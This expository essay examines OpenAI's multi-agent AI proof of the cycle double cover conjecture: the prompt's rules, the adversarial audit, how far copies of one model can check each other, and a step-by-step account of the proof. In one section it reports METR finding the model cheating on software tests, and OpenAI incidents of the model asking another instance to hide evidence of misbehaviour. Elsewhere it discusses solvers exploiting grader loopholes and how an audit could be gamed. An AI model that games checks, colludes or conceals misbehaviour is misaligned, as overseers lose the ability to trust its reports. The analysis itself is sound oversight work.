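Searching only for a proof was a reasonable bet. Suppose again that each attempt at a proof has a 2% chance of success if the conjecture is true, and each attempt at a counterexample has the same chance if it is false. With all 64 agents working on a proof, the search succeeds 73% of the time if the conjecture is true and never if it is false. With 32 agents on each side, it succeeds about 48% of the time either way. The one-sided search is better if the conjecture is more than about 66% likely to be true. Many graph theorists would probably have put the likelihood higher, and the results of Jaeger and Huck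 meant that any counterexample would have been hard to find.

A prompt that assumed an affirmative proof existed would have sent every agent the wrong way on the greedy superstring conjecture, which turned out to be false. The conjecture is about packing a set of strings into one short string that contains them all. The greedy method keeps merging the two strings with the largest overlap, and the conjecture was that its result is never more than twice as long as the best possible. *The Greedy Superstring Conjecture Is False* (2026) describes using GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to explore ways to prove the conjecture and ways to refute it. Work with GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra produced a counterexample that raised the ratio to 9/4, which was then improved to 7/3 and 19/8.

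If the cycle double cover conjecture had been false, OpenAI's rules would have left the root agent with no acceptable way to finish. It couldn't return a partial result or say that the problem was open, and even a fully proved counterexample would have broken the rule to return only with "a complete affirmative proof". The root agent could have kept running until someone stopped it, or broken the rules. It could also have returned a false proof, which would have been worse than wasting computation because it was the only one of these outcomes that would have looked like success.

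Models can produce false proofs that convince people for a while. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its models' attempts at First Proof, a set of ten mathematical problems. OpenAI first believed that the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. In the run on the conjecture, the prompt's safeguard against this was an adversarial audit, in which agents tried to find faults in each candidate proof.

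A more neutral wording is easy to write. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Li, Jiang and Hong (2026), in *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics*, published the prompt they had used to ask GPT-5.6 Sol how fast a common optimisation method converges. They copied most of OpenAI's rules almost word for word, but asked the model to "prove or disprove" a statement and to assume that a complete proof or a counterexample exists. This wording keeps the pressure to finish without telling the model which answer to reach.

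The model produced a sketch of a proof, which the researchers then checked and polished. The statement turned out to be true, so their run doesn't show how the prompt would work with a false one. They also overlooked an instruction when they edited the prompt, which still tells the model to return only when it has found "a complete affirmative proof".

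## How partial work was to be combined and checked

With up to 64 agents writing at once, the root could easily have received more text than it could handle. OpenAI's prompt has rules for what agents may hand back, when ideas may pass from one route to another, and how agents should look for flaws in a candidate proof before the root returns it.

### What agents had to hand back

OpenAI told the root to demand concrete results: lemmas, constructions, equations, or counterexamples to proposed smaller statements. The root had to reject status reports, "vague optimism", and any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" was routine.

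An agent can prove, use or refute a precise lemma without knowing anything about the rest of the search. A counterexample is just as useful, since it can keep every other agent from trying the same failed approach. But the root can't check or pass on a vague report, such as one saying that the flow approach looks promising and is nearly finished.

The phrase about compatibility is unusually specific. In this problem it is often easy to decide how cycles should pass through a single vertex, but hard to make the decisions at all the vertices agree. In the finished proof, the local step takes a few lines, and the whole second lemma is about making the local choices agree. An agent that called that agreement routine would have skipped most of the proof. OpenAI put "routine" in quotation marks, perhaps because someone there had seen agents use the word, on this problem or another.

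Even a concrete statement can mislead when it is read out of context. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, recorded every model call in three long runs of a multi-agent system on an open problem in coding theory. The system saved 93 lemmas in a library for later agents, and 24 of them came from reviews that rejected a proof. One was a correction that a certain calculation gives 4/9, not 5/8. The reviewer wrote it to show that a proof's arithmetic failed, but a later agent would read it as an established fact about the problem. When agents queried the library, 174 of the 1,469 answers cited at least one lemma from a rejection. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this did any harm. OpenAI's prompt doesn't require lemmas to be labeled with their source, so the root would have had to introduce that requirement itself.

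### One round, from start to finish

OpenAI told the root agent to "repeatedly synthesize, challenge, redirect, and launch new rounds" but did not specify the details. The example below shows how a round that followed the prompt might go. Its agents are invented, but the real proof had to close the gap that the first agent leaves.

The root starts three agents, which don't know about each other. The first works with edge labels and returns a construction. At each vertex of a cubic graph, the construction can give the three edges pairs of labels that fit together, but it may give the two ends of an edge different pairs. The second tries an induction and returns a counterexample to the step it needed. The third draws graphs on surfaces and reports that only a routine compatibility check remains.

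The root keeps the first two results and asks the third agent either to prove the remaining check or to state exactly what is missing. It marks the induction as blocked and redirects the second agent to a neglected idea. The first agent's construction now has a clear gap, so the root gives the construction to several other agents and asks whether the pairs can always be made to agree. This is the first time the root shares an idea from one route with agents on another.

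If one of those agents fills the gap, the root sends the candidate proof to agents whose only task is to look for errors. If they find a small error, the root asks the agent that wrote the proof to fix it as a follow-up task. A fatal error may end work on that route. The root then starts another round. It can return the proof only if the checking agents find no errors.

The root has to judge from the agents' reports when a route has shown enough of its strengths and gaps to be worth sharing. If it waits too long, one agent may keep working on a lemma that another has already proved. There may have been only a few rounds. If each took fifteen minutes, fewer than four would fit in the reported time, and the proof could have come from the first.

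*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system with a similar but more rigid round. Several provers work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. A verifier then reads all the answers, lists the gaps, reconciles compatible ideas and updates three shared documents: research notes, candidate proofs and a statement of the current outcome. A summariser writes a short account for the next round. Only the verifier may change the shared documents, so a prover cannot record its own claim as fact. This also makes the verifier a single point of failure. Zámečník and colleagues warn that if it accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat the lemma with growing confidence.

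### The audit list

OpenAI wanted adversarial agents working throughout the run and listed seven things for them to check in every candidate proof. Most are ways a proof can work on typical graphs but fail on some very small ones.

The first check is that the cover uses every edge exactly twice. A list of all seven cycles in the graph of a tetrahedron fails because it uses every edge four times. An agent that wanted to halve such a list would have to prove that it splits into two double covers. A list of only three of the four triangular faces also fails, because it uses each edge of the missing face just once.

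The next error is mistaking a closed trail for a cycle. A closed trail returns to its start without repeating an edge, but it may visit a vertex more than once. In the bowtie (two triangles that share a vertex), one closed trail goes around both triangles and passes through the shared vertex twice. Listing this trail twice uses every edge exactly twice, but the result is not a cycle double cover because the trail is not a cycle. An agent can repair this by splitting the trail into its two triangles, and Oum makes the same kind of repair in his exposition.

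OpenAI's wording, "repeated-edge closed trails", suggests a worse mistake, counting a closed route that uses the same edge twice as a cycle. Every connected graph has a closed route that runs along each edge once in each direction. If such routes counted as cycles, the conjecture would be trivially true, even for graphs with bridges, where it is false.

Parallel edges are the third item. Two vertices joined by two parallel edges form a bridgeless graph whose only cycle has length two, so a proof that assumes every cycle has at least three edges misses it. Parallel edges also complicate reductions, because shrinking one of the two edges to a point turns the other into a loop (an edge from a vertex to itself), and OpenAI's problem statement excludes loops. Oum handles that case separately.

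A graph may also be disconnected. Two separate triangles count as one bridgeless graph, but it has no spanning tree (edges that connect all the vertices without forming a cycle), so a proof can't begin by choosing one. A proof that uses a spanning tree therefore needs a sentence explaining that each connected piece can be covered separately.

The fifth item is cutvertices, vertices whose removal disconnects a connected part of the graph. The bowtie's shared corner is one. The bowtie would refute an agent's claim that every connected bridgeless graph fits on a surface without pinches so that a cycle bounds each face. As Carmesin points out, the discs of the bowtie's only double cover form two spheres that touch at a point.

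A reduction can also fail by creating a bridge. A proof by induction removes part of the graph, covers the smaller graph and puts the missing part back. This fails if the smaller graph has a bridge. For example, deleting one edge of a triangle turns the other two into bridges. Clarke (2014) claimed a proof in *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* that added edges to a bridgeless graph one at a time, and withdrew it three months later. The triangle can't be built that way from a smaller bridgeless graph, though Clarke may have withdrawn the paper for another reason. Souza withdrew an earlier claimed proof, *A Constructive Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (2012), after five days.

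The same danger arises in Oum's reduction to cubic graphs. At a vertex with four or more edges, Oum replaces two of the edges with one that bypasses the vertex. In a triangle with corners *v*, *x* and *y* whose sides *vx* and *vy* are doubled, replacing the two edges from *v* to *x* makes *xy* a bridge. Replacing one edge to *x* and one to *y* creates no bridge. Oum uses a lemma by Herbert Fleischner that guarantees a safe pair among three suitably chosen edges.

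The last item is circular reasoning. The strong embedding conjecture implies the cycle double cover conjecture, so an agent that cites it as a known result has assumed more than it set out to prove. This is easy to miss because the assumption is about surfaces and the conclusion is about lists of cycles. For cubic graphs the two conjectures are equivalent, so the assumption simply restates the conclusion in different terms.

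The list covers the traps peculiar to this conjecture well, but it omits ordinary algebra mistakes and misquoted theorems. *QED* reports that, without a dedicated checker, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models contained errors. The published proof depends on cited theorems, so this was a risk here too. OpenAI also didn't specify how many auditors should read a proof, whether they should start with fresh contexts, or what the root should do if they disagreed.

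### How far copies of one model can check each other

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model that grades proofs can miss serious errors, even though checking a proof looks easier than finding one. A solver writes a proof, a grader lists its faults, and the solver revises it. After enough rounds the grader finds nothing serious, but the proof may still be badly wrong, because the solver has in effect searched for errors the grader can't detect.

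An earlier system accepted a solution only after its grader had approved it five times, yet it accepted solutions to 28 of 30 competition problems, and most were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's prompt that the solver had exploited. In their single rerun, the system accepted 15 solutions, and an automatic marker with access to reference solutions rejected only one of them.

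Their own grader, which they designed to be strict, still passed 17.2% of faulty solutions on a benchmark of 1,000, and failed 26.1% of good ones. Suppose three such graders must all approve a proof. If their errors are independent, a faulty proof gets through with probability

0.172³ ≈ 0.5%.

If all three miss the same errors, the figure stays near 17%. A root that receives 100 faulty candidates would then accept about 17 false proofs per run, compared with about one every two runs if the three erred independently. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody has published the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

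Dang and colleagues take a doubtful lemma out of its proof and give it to fresh copies of the model, some of which try to prove it while others try to disprove it. With Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, their system scored 67.1% on the 30 problems, at about $31 per problem. OpenAI's request for counterexamples to proposed lemmas is similar to this method if the root agent starts the testers without the history of the proof they are testing.

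*QED* reports the most encouraging result for using the same model to write and check proofs. In early versions, which used separate calls for the two roles, the verifier often missed subtle flaws. The developers then split verification into stages, so that the verifier compares the claim word by word with the original problem and checks the citations and overall structure before going through the steps. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the new verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and human experts accepted all 17. With a sample this small, a verifier that is wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. The developers also don't report how many good proofs the verifier rejected. The solved projects cost about $50 to $1,000 each.

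Checking proofs step by step seems to help in general. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this on 21 proofs, mostly from the First Proof challenge, that experts had already judged. An agent that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false facts from unfamiliar fields in a rigorous-looking form. An agent that had to expand every step and justify every outside theorem caught all 10, but it also rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs, including one that relied on a convention specialists take for granted. The stricter check suits a run like OpenAI's, where accepting a false proof would end the search and rejecting a valid one would lead to another round of work.

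Another option is to have a panel of different models check each proof. Xu and colleagues required approval from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the twelve attempts that reached the panel, Gemini approved three that GPT rejected, each claiming to solve the open problem. No expert checked which model was right, but with Gemini as the only judge the system would have announced three solutions. In ten of the twelve cases, Claude also returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the software counted as a rejection, so even a correct proof would have been rejected. The three runs took 186 hours, cost $5,694 and made no progress on the problem.

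Larger collections of results suggest that a fair number of errors survive internal checks. Zámečník and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,780 open problems from research papers, using one prover per problem and no tools. Their system flagged 194 outputs as promising, and they estimate that about 120 solved the problem. The others included invalid arguments, correct proofs of weaker statements, and rediscoveries of known results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release of papers on 372 open problems. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

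A safer design has something other than a language model do the final check. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) ran one copy of GPT-5 as prover and another as verifier. They then had the proof translated into Lean and asked a human to check only that the formal statement matched the original. They reported solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 22 of 66 conjectures in number theory, though the human checks were still under way. OpenAI's prompt doesn't mention Lean. Both people and Lean have checked the cycle double cover proof, but nothing public shows that either did so before the root returned it.

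GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in software tests is another reason to want outside checks of its work. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model METR had run in the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

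METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can change the cheating rate, and software tests are not proofs. There is no sign that the model cheated in the run on the conjecture. But a model could try to pass the "survives adversarial audit" test without a correct proof, for example by giving the auditors a lenient task. OpenAI had told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. When the author, the auditors and the root are all copies of that model, the root's report that a proof passed its audit is weak evidence on its own.

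### One chain of argument and no log

The published proof offers little evidence of whether the root ever combined partial results. OpenAI's paper gives a single short argument with two lemmas. The first turns suitable pairs of edge labels into a double cover, and the second shows that such pairs always exist. Different agents could have found the two lemmas, but one agent could just as plausibly have written both, since the second takes only about a page. Codex wrote the paper afterwards and could have removed any signs that parts of the proof came from different agents.

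The text directly covers some items on the audit list. OpenAI states that two parallel edges count as a cycle, and the first lemma ensures every vertex has degree zero or two in each piece of the cover, which rules out closed trails that revisit a vertex. Auditors may have insisted on these details, but a careful author who had read the problem statement would have included them anyway.

Thomas Bloom's guess, in The Decoder, that the AI "keeps trying small variations" fits one persistent agent as well as it fits sixty. There is weak evidence that a large team wasn't necessary. In *Graph Puzzles III.1*, Ulyanov (2026) proved Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture, a related statement about splitting a graph into cycles, essentially with GPT-5.6 Pro, using two iterations of a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of extra hints. Ulyanov mentions no team of subagents, though the hints may have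 provided some of the redirection that OpenAI left to the root agent.

A log could show whether one agent found the whole proof or the root merged parts from several, if it had timestamps and recorded each agent's task, the history it started with, every message it received and every result it returned. A reader could then find where the pairs of labels, the linear equations and the argument that solves them first appeared. If all three first appeared in one agent's work, and no earlier message had given it any of them, then that agent found the whole proof. If the agent that solved the equations had received them from elsewhere, then the root's merging contributed to the proof. The audit would deserve some trust if its reports showed that it had rejected a dozen false proofs before passing this one, but it would be nearly untested if it had passed the first proof it checked.

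Such logs are feasible. Xu and colleagues recorded 51,754 events, enough to trace individual lemmas back to the reviews they came from. The traces also exposed faults that were not visible in the finished output, such as agents nested 108 levels deep in a system that was supposed to stop at five. OpenAI has disclosed less. Willison called its August release, which included the model's own reconstruction of the proofs, "a decent level of transparency". According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs in the October release came with prompts and summaries of the model's attempts. A summary written afterward is a poor substitute for a log, because its author already knows which idea worked and can easily leave out the agents that contributed nothing.

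## The proof, step by step

The proof needs little beyond adding 0s and 1s. The idea is to give every edge two of eight labels so that the edges with any one label form cycles. Every edge then lies on exactly two of these cycles, one for each of its labels. Suitable labels are easy to find around a single vertex, but the labels chosen at the two ends of an edge may not match. The proof expresses the requirement that they match as a system of linear equations, and a short counting argument shows that the system always has a solution.

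### Reducing to cubic graphs

It is enough to prove the theorem for cubic graphs without loops. This reduction is standard, and OpenAI cites a 1985 survey by Jaeger for it instead of proving it. *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (Kintali, 2026) spells out a version that needs no outside theorem.

The proof starts with any bridgeless graph. It sets loops aside, since each loop is itself a cycle and can be listed twice at the end. It then replaces each vertex with a ring of new vertices, one for each edge that met the old vertex, and attaches each of those edges to its own new vertex. A vertex where five edges met becomes a ring of five, and a vertex where two edges met becomes two vertices joined by a pair of parallel edges. Each new vertex meets two ring edges and one old edge, so the new graph is cubic.

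The new graph also has no bridge, because every edge lies on a cycle. Each ring edge lies on its ring. Each old edge lay on a cycle of the original graph, and you can complete that cycle in the new graph by going part of the way round each ring it meets.

If the cubic graph has a double cover, shrinking every ring back to a point removes the ring edges and leaves each original edge in exactly two members of the list. A cycle that passed through one ring twice becomes a closed trail that revisits a vertex, like the trail around both triangles of the bowtie, and you can split it into cycles at that vertex.

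### Labels that cancel at every vertex

The labels are the eight triples of 0s and 1s that make up F_2^3. You add them coordinate by coordinate with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. Any triple added to itself gives 000 (written 0 from here on), so adding and subtracting are the same, and a term can move to the other side of an equation unchanged.

A nowhere-zero F_2^3-flow gives each edge a nonzero triple so that the triples at every vertex add up to 0. If the three edges at a vertex of a cubic graph have the triples *x*, *y* and *z*, then *x* + *y* + *z* = 0, so *z* = *x* + *y*. These triples are all different, because if two were equal, the third would be 0.

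Jaeger and Kilpatrick independently proved in the 1970s that every bridgeless graph has such a flow. Kilpatrick's proof was in a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. OpenAI cites the result without proving it, but Oum includes a later argument by Jaeger that is short enough to give here.

Suppose first that disconnecting the graph requires removing at least three edges. If every edge is doubled, it requires removing at least six. A theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams then guarantees three spanning trees, no two of which share an edge. When the doubled edges are merged again, each edge lies in at most two of the trees, because it had only two copies.

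Given one of the trees, each edge outside it completes exactly one cycle with edges of the tree. Let *F* be the set of edges that lie on an odd number of these cycles. Every cycle uses two edges at each vertex it visits, so *F* has an even number of edges at every vertex. *F* also contains every edge outside the tree, since each such edge lies only on the cycle it completes.

The three trees give three such sets. The first coordinate of an edge's label is 1 if the edge is in the first set and 0 if it isn't, and the second and third coordinates follow the same rule for the second and third sets. Each coordinate then adds up to 0 at every vertex. No edge has the label 0, because every edge is outside at least one tree and therefore in at least one set.

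That leaves graphs that you can disconnect by removing two edges. For these, you can shrink one of the two edges to a point, label the smaller graph, and give the shrunken edge the same label as its partner. If the smaller graph has another such pair, you repeat the process.

### Why pairs of labels are enough

A flow gives each edge one label, but a double cover needs two. A graph has a double cover if you can give every edge a pair of different elements of F_2^3 so that, at every vertex, each of the eight elements appears in the pairs of either zero or two edges.

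To see this, pick one element *s* and look only at the edges whose pair contains it. Every vertex meets zero or two of these edges, so if you walk along one of them, there is exactly one way to continue until you return to where you started. The edges with *s* therefore form separate cycles. Do this for all eight elements and list every cycle. An edge with the pair {*s*, *s′*} lies on exactly two of these cycles, one for *s* and one for *s′*.

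For any such choice of pairs, adding the two elements of each pair gives a flow. No sum is 0, because the two elements differ, and the sums at each vertex add up to 0, because every element that appears there appears twice. The proof works in reverse, starting from a flow and looking for pairs that add up to it.

### Choosing pairs at one vertex

Take a vertex *v* whose edges *a*, *b* and *c* have the flow values *x*, *y* and *z*. Choose any element *t* of F_2^3 and assign these pairs:

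- edge *a* gets {*t*, *t* + *x*}
- edge *b* gets {*t* + *x*, *t* + *z*}
- edge *c* gets {*t*, *t* + *z*}

Kintali pictures this as a triangle with corners *t*, *t* + *x* and *t* + *z*, whose sides are the three pairs. Each corner lies on two sides, so each of those three elements appears twice at *v*, and the other five don't appear. Each pair adds up to the flow value of its edge. For *b*, the two copies of *t* cancel, which leaves *x* + *z* = *y*.

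The element *t* is free, so there are eight ways to place the triangle at each vertex. The shift *t_v* is the choice of *t* at *v*.

The vertex at the other end of *a* has its own triangle, which may give a different pair to *a*. Both pairs add up to *x*, but the eight elements of F_2^3 form four such pairs, so two chosen at random would match only a quarter of the time. The shifts have to make the two pairs match on every edge at once.

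### Agreement as a system of equations

Order the three edges at each vertex in any way you like. Define the offset of an edge at *v* as 0 if the edge comes first or third in the order, and as the flow value of the first edge if it comes second. All three pairs at *v* then have the same form. An edge *e* with offset *g_v* gets

{*t_v* + *g_v*, *t_v* + *g_v* + *f*(*e*)},

where *f*(*e*) is its flow value.

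Let *e* join *u* and *v*, and write *p* for *f*(*e*). The two ends offer the pairs {*A*, *A* + *p*} and {*B*, *B* + *p*}, where *A* = *t_u* + *g_u* and *B* = *t_v* + *g_v*. These are the same pair exactly when *A* = *B* or *A* = *B* + *p*, which is to say when *A* + *B* is either 0 or *p*. Let *ε_e* be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Then *A* + *B* = *ε_e* *p*. With *d_e* = *g_u* + *g_v* for the sum of the two offsets, the condition becomes

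*t_u* + *t_v* + *ε_e* *f*(*e*) = *d_e*.

Each edge gives one such equation. The flow values and the *d_e* are known, and the unknowns are a shift for each vertex and a bit *ε_e* for each edge. If the system has a solution, every edge gets the same pair from both ends, and the theorem follows.

Counting equations and unknowns doesn't settle whether the system has a solution. A cubic graph with *n* vertices has 3*n*/2 edges, and each edge's equation is three equations, one for each coordinate, so there are 9*n*/2 equations. There are also 9*n*/2 unknown bits, 3*n* for the shifts and 3*n*/2 for the *ε_e*. But adding the same triple to every shift changes nothing, because it enters each equation twice and cancels. Since there are as many equations as unknowns, this freedom means the equations can't all be independent, and dependent equations may contradict each other.

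### A complete example

The smallest case has two vertices, *u* and *v*, joined by three edges *a*, *b* and *c* with the flow values *x*, *y* and *z* = *x* + *y*. For example, the values could be *x* = 100, *y* = 010 and *z* = 110. The edge order is *a*, *b*, *c* at *u* but *b*, *a*, *c* at *v*.

At *u*, edge *b* comes second and has offset *x*. At *v*, edge *a* comes second and has offset *y*. The other offsets are 0, so *d_a* = *y*, *d_b* = *x* and *d_c* = 0.

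If both shifts are 0, the two ends agree about *c* but not about *a* or *b*, as the third and fourth columns show.

| Edge | Flow value | Pair at *u*, with *t_u* = 0 | Pair at *v*, with *t_v* = 0 | Pair at *v*, with *t_v* = *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *x* | {0, *x*} | {*y*, *z*} | {0, *x*} |
| *b* | *y* | {*x*, *z*} | {0, *y*} | {*x*, *z*} |
| *c* | *z* | {0, *z*} | {0, *z*} | {0, *z*} |

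The three equations are:

- for *a*: *t_u* + *t_v* + *ε_a* *x* = *y*
- for *b*: *t_u* + *t_v* + *ε_b* *y* = *x*
- for *c*: *t_u* + *t_v* + *ε_c* *z* = 0

The equation for *a* requires *t_u* + *t_v* to be *y* or *z*, depending on *ε_a*. The equation for *b* requires *x* or *z*, and the equation for *c* requires 0 or *z*. Only *z* satisfies all three, so we can take *t_u* = 0, *t_v* = *z* and every *ε* equal to 1. The equations then become *z* + *x* = *y*, *z* + *y* = *x* and *z* + *z* = 0, which are all true. The last column of the table now matches the pairs at *u*.

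We get the cycles by collecting the edges on which each element appears. The element 0 appears on *a* and *c*, *x* on *a* and *b*, and *z* on *b* and *c*, so each gives a cycle of two parallel edges. The other five elements appear nowhere. Every edge lies on exactly two of the three cycles, as required.

### Why the equations always have a solution

The elimination method taught at school, which adds one linear equation to another so that an unknown disappears, also works with 0s and 1s. It ends either in a solution or in the equation 0 = 1. Every equation it produces is a sum of some of the original ones, so if the system had no solution, some of its original equations would add up to 0 = 1. The proof shows that this never happens, so the system has a solution.

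Each edge contributes three equations, one per coordinate. Record which of them you use in a triple *r_e*, the dual label of the edge. For example, 101 means the first and third equations, and 000 means none. For any triple *s*, write *r* · *s* for the sum of the coordinates of *s* that *r* selects, so 101 · 110 = 1 + 0 = 1. The selected equations for the edge *e* then add up to

*r_e* · *t_u* + *r_e* · *t_v* + *ε_e* (*r_e* · *f*(*e*)) = *r_e* · *d_e*.

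We now add these up over all edges and suppose that every unknown cancels. The bit *ε_e* occurs only in the equation for *e*, so it cancels only if *r_e* · *f*(*e*) = 0. The shift *t_v* occurs in the equations of the three edges at *v*, so it cancels only if their three dual labels add up to 0. We need to show that the right-hand sides also add up to 0 under these two conditions.

Each *d_e* is the sum of two offsets, one from each end of the edge, so we can sum the right-hand side over vertices instead of edges. At a vertex *v* with its edges in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the offsets of *a* and *c* are 0 and the offset of *b* is *x*. So *v* contributes a single bit, *λ* = *r_b* · *x*.

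The key to the proof is that *λ* is 1 if an odd number of the three dual labels at *v* are nonzero, and 0 if an even number are. The conditions at *v* are

*r_a* · *x* = 0, *r_b* · *y* = 0, *r_c* · *z* = 0 and *r_a* + *r_b* + *r_c* = 0.

Substituting *r_a* + *r_b* for *r_c* and *x* + *y* for *z* in the third condition and multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them are 0 by the first two conditions, which leaves *r_a* · *y* + *r_b* · *x* = 0, so *r_a* · *y* also equals *λ*. The same substitution for *r_c* gives *r_c* · *x* = *r_a* · *x* + *r_b* · *x* = *λ*.

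If *λ* = 1, then *r_a*, *r_b* and *r_c* each give 1 when paired with *x* or *y*, so all three dual labels are nonzero. The number of nonzero dual labels is therefore odd.

If *λ* = 0, all three dual labels at *v* give 0 with both *x* and *y*. Of the eight possible triples, four give 0 with *x*, and only two of those also give 0 with *y*. One is 000, and the other depends on *x* and *y* (for *x* = 100 and *y* = 010, it is 001). So each dual label at *v* is either 000 or the other triple. Since the three labels add up to 0, the other triple must occur an even number of times, either zero or two.

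The right-hand sides therefore add up to 0 if the total number of nonzero dual labels, counted at every vertex, is even, and to 1 if it is odd. This count includes each edge with a nonzero dual label twice, once at each end, so the total is even and the right-hand sides add up to 0. Since the equations cannot add up to 0 = 1, they have a solution, and every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

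In the two-vertex example, the dual labels 010 for *a*, 100 for *b* and 110 for *c* satisfy both conditions, so all the unknowns cancel. The right-hand sides contribute 1 from *a* (the second coordinate of *y*), 1 from *b* (the first coordinate of *x*) and 0 from *c*, which add up to 0 modulo 2. If *d_b* had been 0 instead of *x*, the sum would have been 1, and no shifts could have made the two ends agree.

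### Why three coordinates

It is partly luck that F_2^3 works. With four coordinates instead of three, the case *λ* = 0 fails because three nonzero labels would give 0 with both *x* and *y*, and those three add up to 0. A vertex could then have three nonzero dual labels while contributing nothing to the sum, so the final count would prove nothing.

A better counting argument can't fix this failure, because the equations sometimes have no solution. Radek Hušek and Robert Šámal, in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers*, set up the same equations for flows with any number of coordinates. On a planar cubic graph without bridges, the equations always have a solution. Every non-planar cubic graph without bridges has a flow with five coordinates for which the equations have no solution, and four coordinates are enough if the graph is 3-edge-colourable.

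With two coordinates, the counting argument works but the flow may not exist. The only nonzero values are 01, 10 and 11, and all three must appear at every vertex, so the flow would be a 3-edge-colouring, which some bridgeless cubic graphs don't have. So three is the only number of coordinates for which every bridgeless cubic graph has a flow and every flow leads to a cover.

### Colourable graphs and snarks

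The equations are unnecessary for 3-edge-colourable cubic graphs. Given two different nonzero elements *x* and *y*, we can assign the pair {0, *x*} to every red edge, {0, *y*} to every blue edge and {*x*, *y*} to every green edge. Each of the three elements then appears twice at every vertex, and both ends of an edge have the same pair because the pair depends only on the colour. The edges containing a given element form the same cycles as in the old argument that takes the colours two at a time. OpenAI describes the condition on pairs as "a suitably relaxed variant" of such a colouring.

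The equations show the same thing, because if you list the edges at every vertex in the order red, blue, green, each edge has the same offset at both ends. Every *d_e* is therefore 0, and setting all the unknowns to 0 is a solution. The two-vertex example is one of these easy graphs, and it needed solving only because the edges were in a different order at *v*. Hušek and Šámal consider the nonzero right-hand side the key novelty of OpenAI's proof, since Tutte's earlier correspondence between two-coordinate flows and covers is the case where that side is 0.

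A snark has no such colouring. The standard example is the Petersen graph, which consists of an outer pentagon, an inner five-pointed star and five spokes joining them. It has no cycle shorter than five edges, which is enough to rule out such a colouring.

Suppose that you could colour its edges. The red and blue edges would form cycles that together pass through all ten vertices, and each cycle would have an even number of edges because the colours alternate. An even cycle in this graph has at least six edges, so there is only room for one. If you number the vertices 0 to 9 along that cycle, each of the other five edges must join vertices that are four or five steps apart, because a shorter span would create a cycle of three or four edges, and the graph has none. They can't all join opposite vertices, because then 0, 5, 6 and 1 would form a cycle of four. So one of them spans four steps,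 say from 0 to 4. The extra edge at 5 can only go to 9, 0 or 1. Vertex 0 already has its extra edge, and going to 9 or 1 would create the four-edge cycle 0, 4, 5, 9 or 0, 4, 5, 1, so the colouring can't exist.

The Petersen graph does have a cycle double cover. It consists of the outer pentagon and five more pentagons that each use one outer edge, two spokes and two edges of the inner star. Any two of the six pentagons share exactly one edge, and the 15 pairs account for all 15 edges. If you label the pentagons with six different elements of F_2^3, every edge gets a different pair of labels.

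So the obstacle was the lack of a rule that would work for all snarks, not any individual snark. In a snark, the flow has to use all three coordinates and more than three different values, so the triple of values generally differs from vertex to vertex. A choice of pairs that works at one vertex then does little to determine what works at the next, and there are no colours to coordinate the choices. The equations coordinate them instead, and the proof that the equations have a solution works whether or not the graph is a snark.

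### Geelen's and Oum's versions

OpenAI's original proof uses dual vector spaces to show that the equations have a solution. The dual labels are linear maps from F_2^3 to {0, 1}. This argument is correct and compact, but hard to follow for a reader who hasn't taken linear algebra. The two best-known rewrites replace the maps with ordinary triples, as does the explanation here.

Oum presented a modified proof in a talk on 16 July, six days after the announcement. The written version also removes the arbitrary order of the edges. Each edge at *v* gets the pair formed by adding *t_v* to the flow values of the other two edges. If the values at *v* are *x*, *y* and *z*, the edge *a* with value *x* gets {*t_v* + *y*, *t_v* + *z*}, and so on. These are the same triangles as OpenAI's with the shifts renamed, but no edge is treated differently any more. In the two-vertex example, both ends agree from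 the start with *t_u* = *t_v* = 0.

Oum's account is longer than OpenAI's, mainly because it proves most of what OpenAI cites. It assumes only Fleischner's lemma, for the reduction to cubic graphs, and the theorem on spanning trees. The original is so short partly because Jaeger and Kilpatrick had already done a good deal of the work. (Kintali and Carmesin get the flow from a later and stronger theorem by Paul Seymour.)

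Jim Geelen wrote *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* to clarify the proof to himself, and it is the shortest complete account. He calls the pairs an "edge-bicolouring" and the shifts "vertex potentials", and argues by contradiction, deriving 0 = 1. At each vertex, he takes the three edges in cyclic order and uses the flow value of the next edge as each edge's offset, so all three edges contribute the same bit to the sum.

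That changes the last step. Let *X* be the set of vertices where this bit is 0. An edge adds 1 to the right-hand side exactly when only one of its ends is in *X*, and any such edge has a nonzero dual label. Every vertex in *X* meets an even number of edges with nonzero dual labels, so an even number of these edges leave *X*. The right-hand side is therefore 0, and the supposed contradiction 0 = 1 can't arise. Geelen doesn't need to count the nonzero dual labels at vertices outside *X*.

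### Eight subgraphs, and perhaps five

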